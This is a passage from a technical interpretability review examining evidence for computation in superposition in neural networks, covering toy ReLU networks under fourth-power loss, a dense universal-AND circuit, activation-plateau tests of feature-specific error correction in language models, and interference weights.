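where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs.

When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices for M, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose again at larger values. To check whether the mixing had only helped training find a superposed solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean labels. Its loss immediately returned to that of the naive solution.

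A rank argument suggests why mixing matters so much. When only one input is active, with positive value v, each neuron outputs v times a fixed number, and the 100 outputs are v times one column of a fixed 100 × 100 matrix. The ideal matrix is the identity, but the signal passes through 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank at most 50. The best approximation to the identity at that rank has a total squared error of 50. The naive solution has the same error, so with clean labels no network of this kind can do better on such inputs.

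With mixing, the target is I + M, which stretches some directions more than others. Fifty neurons can then capture the 50 most stretched directions and leave a smaller error than without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues found something similar in the trained weights, where the neurons read from and write to roughly the top 50 singular vectors of I + M and make little use of the rest.

They have not fully reverse-engineered the network. The weights they built by hand from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network. Still, the experiments with clean labels are strong evidence that the original advantage did not come from superposed computation.

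The network had also looked superposed. It responded to all 100 inputs in a similar way, at about 70% of the correct strength, and spread each one over several neurons. Shared neurons and evenly treated inputs therefore don't prove that a network computes more functions than it has neurons.

### The same network with a fourth-power loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the labels were exactly ReLU(x). Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. The network still learned half the ReLUs and ignored the rest when trained to minimise the squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained to minimise the fourth power of the error. The naive solution had 28 times the loss of the network trained on the fourth power, and a stronger baseline,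 which adds a constant to the outputs for the ignored inputs, had 26 times.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all of them spread the error evenly over the 100 functions, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 4.

The rank argument helps explain why the exponent has to be above 2. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a general lower limit on interference in linear readouts. With 100 features and 50 neurons, if the output for the active feature is g, the root-mean-square interference across the other 99 outputs is at least about 0.1g. The table compares the calculated errors when one input has the value 1, averaged over all choices of that input and assuming that a shared solution spreads the interference evenly.

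| Solution | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared, g = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Shared, g = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.006 |

A squared error gives sharing no advantage here. A fourth-power error penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, and g = 0.82 minimises it. The trained network's outputs have an average slope of 0.81, close to this value, where the true ReLU has a slope of 1. The network's measured advantage over the naive solution is smaller than expected from the table, probably because several inputs are often active at once and the interference isn't perfectly even.

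Whether the network "computes 100 ReLUs" depends partly on how we measure error. On inputs with one positive feature, its total squared error must be higher than the naive solution's because the small interference terms add up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report a squared error for each function far below the baselines, but they calculate it only on inputs where that function's own input is positive, which leaves out interference in outputs that should be zero. This doesn't undermine the claim of superposition, because an active output of about 0.81 is easy to tell from interference of about 0.08. A later threshold could remove the interference, though it would also remove genuine inputs that are weak.

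### The code inside the network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Its input weights fall into two clearly separated groups, one large and positive (around 0.34) and the other small and negative (around −0.02). The large weights connect each input to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. With codewords of this size, two inputs share 0.6 neurons on average, so the network can usually distinguish them. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, so each output depends on roughly the same neurons that encode its input.

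To test this description, they took the hidden activations that one input produces and moved them to the neurons in another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the largest output became the one that corresponds to the second input. This confirms that the output depends on which neurons are active. But the large weights are all fairly similar in size, so the transplanted activations closely resemble the ones the second input would have produced. I would not expect the transplant alone to rule out many alternatives.

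A harder test was to build networks from the description. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the trained codewords and replaced all the weights using three numbers: one value for connections inside a codeword, one for connections outside it, and a scale for the outputs. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. When they also replaced the codewords with designed ones that had five neurons per input, used every neuron equally and overlapped little, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's. Random codes, with no attempt to reduce overlap, had 1.90 times the trained network's loss, still far below the naive solution's 28 times.

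Some details remain unexplained. The weights inside codewords vary more than the three-number description allows, and this variation improves performance. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variance. These gaps concern the last 10% or so of the loss, so they don't put the main mechanism in doubt.

### A dense circuit for the universal AND

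Training can also produce a very different kind of superposed circuit. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal-AND task, where a layer must make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. The main setting had 100 inputs with three active at a time, 1,000 neurons, and a trained linear readout for each of the 4,950 pairs.

Newgas found that trained neurons connect to every input, whereas the sparse theoretical design described at the beginning connects each neuron to a small random subset. Each trained neuron uses two weight values, one positive and one negative, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, depending on which value they assign to each input. The table gives the output of each class with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active.

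| Inputs on | Both weights positive (A) | First positive (B1) | Second positive (B2) | Both negative (C) | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Every neuron helps compute every AND, and a different combination of the same classes gives XOR or any other function of the two inputs.

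Newgas estimates that with s active inputs and d neurons, the variance of the dense circuit's noise is on the order of s²/d, compared with roughly s/√d for the sparse design, ignoring logarithms. The dense circuit is therefore more accurate when few inputs are active. At ten or more active inputs, training started to produce worse solutions, such as adding the two inputs together.

This is good evidence that training can reuse neurons heavily, but weaker evidence that it has to learn a special mechanism to do so. When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readouts, the readouts followed a similar pattern, and learned input weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. This fits the theorem about random networks, in which every AND is readable before training. The experimenter also supplied the 4,950 readouts, whereas in a language model we would have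 to show that later layers contain something like them.

The dense circuit also makes superposed computation harder to find in real models. A method that looks for a small set of neurons behind each function could find the codewords in the fourth-power network, which use about a tenth of the neurons, but it would find nothing in Newgas's network, where every function uses all of them.

### What made the positive case convincing

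The fourth-power network is better evidence because its results rule out specific alternatives. The baselines show how well a network can do without sharing neurons, including by adding a constant. Because the labels are clean, the network cannot gain an advantage from some other task. The codewords give a mechanism, and new networks built from them achieve most of the performance. The original compressed-computation result was supported only by a comparison with a naive baseline that did not account for the mixing.

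Most claims about dictionaries have none of these. A count of latents comes without an estimate of how well the layer could do if each neuron worked alone. Even when an intervention shows that a latent matters, it rarely shows how the neurons produce it. Comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's is a step towards finding a mechanism, but most latents that match no neuron do badly on this check.

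The fourth-power toy network shows that gradient descent can produce superposed computation, but not that it does so in language models. The network is a single layer with independent inputs and a loss chosen to encourage sharing. Language models train on a different loss, and their layers have no fixed list of targets.

### Error correction in language models

If a network computes with overlapping features, each active feature causes small false readings for others. These errors would build up over several layers, so Hänni and colleagues argue that the network needs to suppress them while letting real features through. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for this selective suppression.

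Researchers had already observed that changing a language model's activations has little effect on later layers until the change reaches a certain size. The range below that size is called an activation plateau. If the model corrects errors selectively, the plateau should end sooner along a feature's direction than along a mixture of two features, since a mixture looks more like interference.

In the main experiments, they rotated an activation vector at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved, taking the median over 30 short text prompts. For each pair of directions, they found the rotation at which this response crossed a threshold, first for each direction alone and then for a range of mixtures of the two.

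They modelled the response to a change v as an increasing function of

w₁|f₁ · v|^p + w₂|f₂ · v|^p + …

where the fᵢ are the candidate directions, the weights wᵢ say how sensitive the model is to each, and p is the exponent they want to estimate. If p is 2 and two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, every mixture of them is exactly as sensitive as either one, so nothing marks out the original pair. More generally, with p = 2 the sum is a quadratic form with at most as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions. It can't make every feature more sensitive than the mixtures around it, least of all when there are more features than dimensions.

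When p is above 2, spreading a change over two directions weakens its effect. A change split evenly between two equally sensitive directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one of them to have the same effect. That is 12% larger at p = 3 and 41% larger in the limit of infinite p, where each direction has its own independent threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured much smaller exponents. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for their medians.

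| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra change needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

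A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, without using labels. The random differences are the most demanding control because they also average differences between real activations, but the prompts in each pair have no concept in common.

The effect is small but seems real. For contrastive directions, the average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text and the way they measured the response. It was also above 2 in five other language models. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

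They also tried the method on a toy network that removes noise from its inputs, with 4, 8 or 16 features per neuron and 1,024 neurons. The true feature directions are known in this network, and those directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to a true feature gave only 2.3 to 2.6, and random directions gave 2. So the modest exponents in language models could come from directions that are only roughly right. The toy network has two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function, so its exact values don't transfer to language models.

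### Do SAE directions pass because they are features?

This test is among the better evidence against the artifact explanation, because it measures how the model responds to SAE directions without relying on the SAE's reconstruction error or on descriptions of the latents. A dictionary of arbitrary directions should fail the test, as the random controls did. But passing it does not show that each latent is a separate feature.

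A direction only needs to be near a feature to pass the test. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the feature, the toy exponents are already at least as high as those of the SAE directions. Two latents that split one feature could each be that close to it, and each would pass when paired with a latent for something else.

Composed latents may pass the test too. Suppose the model has separate features for red, blue, triangle and square, and responds to the sum of the cubed projections onto them (p = 3). One latent points halfway between red and triangle, and another halfway between blue and square. A change of length 1 gives a sum of 0.71 along either latent and 0.50 along an even mixture of the two. The mixture therefore needs a 12% larger change to reach the same sum, the same as for two single features. The test would give an exponent of 3 for both kinds of latent, although the model computes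 no conjunctions in this example.

The same method could be more informative if researchers chose the pairs differently. In the example, the "red triangle" direction is an even mixture of "red" and "triangle", so the model should be 12% less sensitive to it than to either part. But if the model has a separate feature for red triangles, it should be more sensitive to this direction than to the neighbouring mixtures. If two latents are pieces of one feature that lies between them, the model should be most sensitive to a direction somewhere between the two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't report either comparison.

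Their SAE sample also provides little evidence about the surplus latents. They tested only the 33 most active of the dictionary's roughly 16,000 latents (0.2%), while the surplus consists mostly of rare ones. Rare latents are also less stable across seeds and more likely to stay near their random starting points.

An exponent above 2 may also have causes other than computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a tendency to push activations back towards the region where they normally lie. In early attempts to find features by maximising the exponent p, they found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features, and concluded that p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient. A model could also have thresholds that filter out small readings for features it merely stores, which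 could produce p above 2 even if no layer computed more functions than it had neurons. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that language models treat some directions as special, but only indirect evidence about how many functions they compute.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that add up to the original. Training encourages only a few pieces to matter on any given input. To check this, they randomly remove pieces predicted to be unimportant and compare the network's output with the original output.

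For claims about computation, decomposing a network's weights has a clear advantage over using a transcoder. The pieces must sum to the original weights, and the decomposition adds no ReLUs, whereas a transcoder adds one for every latent.

The fourth-power network shows how such a decomposition could reveal more mechanisms than neurons. Its input weights can be divided by neuron, which gives 50 pieces, or by input, which gives 100. When two inputs are active, the division by input needs two pieces, while the division by neuron needs about 11. A method that favors using few pieces at a time should therefore produce the 100 pieces. In the naive solution, half of the inputs have no useful weights, so dividing by input would give only 50.

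But a count of pieces has some of the same problems as a count of latents. The original compressed-computation network also spread its weights over all 100 inputs, so dividing it by input would give about 100 pieces, even though its advantage came from mixing. The count would need the same comparisons that settled the dispute about that network. Braun and colleagues designed the compressed-computation task as a test for parameter decomposition, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their version the same way now that they largely know the correct answer.

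### Interference in the weights

Superposition should also show up in the connections between features. If one layer writes a feature along direction w and a later layer reads another feature along direction r, the effective weight between them is r · w. When directions overlap, this weight is rarely zero, even if the features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

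For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and stores a million features along random directions of length one. The weight between two unrelated features is typically about 0.016, compared with 1 between a feature and its own readout. If 50 unrelated features are active, their interference typically totals around 0.11, which the network can tolerate. But across the million features, the squared interference weights add up to about 244. Someone who examined the weights without considering which features are active together would see mostly interference.

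We would therefore expect to find many small, apparently meaningless weights under superposition, but we would also expect them from a dictionary full of arbitrary latents, because random directions have dot products of the same size. Signs that the network has adapted to interference are more useful evidence. For example, the fourth-power network reduces its outputs, which limits how much each active input disturbs the others. Similarly, in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, one neuron cancels another's unwanted effect.

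Borobia and colleagues measured a related quantity in published dictionaries, the interference that remains after the best possible linear readout of each latent. They compared it with the theoretical minimum for the same number of latents and dimensions. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, so a value close to the minimum is not evidence of what a network has learned. Interference in the 40 published matrices they examined, 24 from SAEs and 16 from MLPs, was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. When they trained SAEs identically on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess shrank to 0.4% to 0.7% in all ten layers they compared.

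Most of the excess therefore comes from something the model learned, not just from fitting an SAE. But like the seed test on an untrained GPT-2, this control doesn't distinguish features from artifacts built on learned features, such as composed latents.

### Why a count of dimensions is not enough

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing a layer's dimensions with the number of functions that can be read from it doesn't identify the mechanism either.

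They study a layer that stores m binary features along random directions, with k of them active at once. A separate threshold unit reads the AND of each pair by adding the readings for the two features, so the sum should be 2 when both are on and 1 when only one is. They calculate how many dimensions the stored vector needs. When m is vastly larger than k, the answers, in units of k log m, are:

| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 1.5 | Best threshold |
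|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16 | 4 |
| Every output is correct on nearly all inputs | 8 | 2 |

With the threshold fixed at 1.5, meeting either requirement takes four times as many dimensions as with the best threshold. At either threshold, the first requirement takes twice as many dimensions as the second, because the ANDs share their readings. If the reading for one inactive feature is very high, its ANDs with many active features can all fail at once. Such failures can account for most of the average error count even if they are extremely rare. In one simulation with an astronomically large number of features, all 4,096 sampled inputs gave perfect outputs, although the expected number of errors per input was about 10¹⁹. Conversely, a layer with a very low average error rate per AND can still get at least one AND wrong on most inputs.

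These figures also assume that the layer stores features along random directions. Li and colleagues point to a nonlinear code that needs only 2k dimensions, however many features there are. Number the features 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let S be the set of active ones. The code consists of the coefficients of the polynomial

P(y) = product of (y − l)² over all l in S

apart from the leading coefficient, which is always 1. P(i) is zero if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't. So P(i) + P(j) is zero exactly when both i and j are active, and a single threshold unit can check this, because the sum is a linear function of the coefficients plus a constant. If features 2 and 5 are active, P(2) + P(5) is 0, while P(2) + P(3) is 4. With two active features, four numbers are enough to read the AND of every pair, even for a thousand features.

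No trained network is likely to use this code, because the coefficients become enormous and tiny relative errors would ruin the result. But the code uses far fewer dimensions than there are features or functions that can be read from it, and it doesn't store each feature along its own direction. Most of the nonlinear computation happens in converting the active set into coefficients, before the threshold units read them. Li and colleagues conclude that a width far below the number of features is compatible with several mechanisms.

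A network can also handle many facts while computing only one function. Suppose it must decide whether a first and last name belong to the same famous person, and no two people share a first or last name. It can assign each first name a different number and the matching last name the negative of that number. The sum of the two numbers, z, is zero only for correct pairs, so two neurons, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), can detect any mismatch. This works for any number of people, but the network computes a single yes-or-no answer rather than a separate AND for each person.

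Li and colleagues propose a test that does not rely on counting latents. In a toy network with known features, researchers would estimate the direction the network uses to read each feature, along with a common set of weights and a threshold for the ANDs. If the network computes the ANDs by adding these readings, the few highest and lowest readings on an input should predict whether any ANDs fail and which ones. A network that uses another mechanism, such as a nonlinear code, should fail on different inputs.
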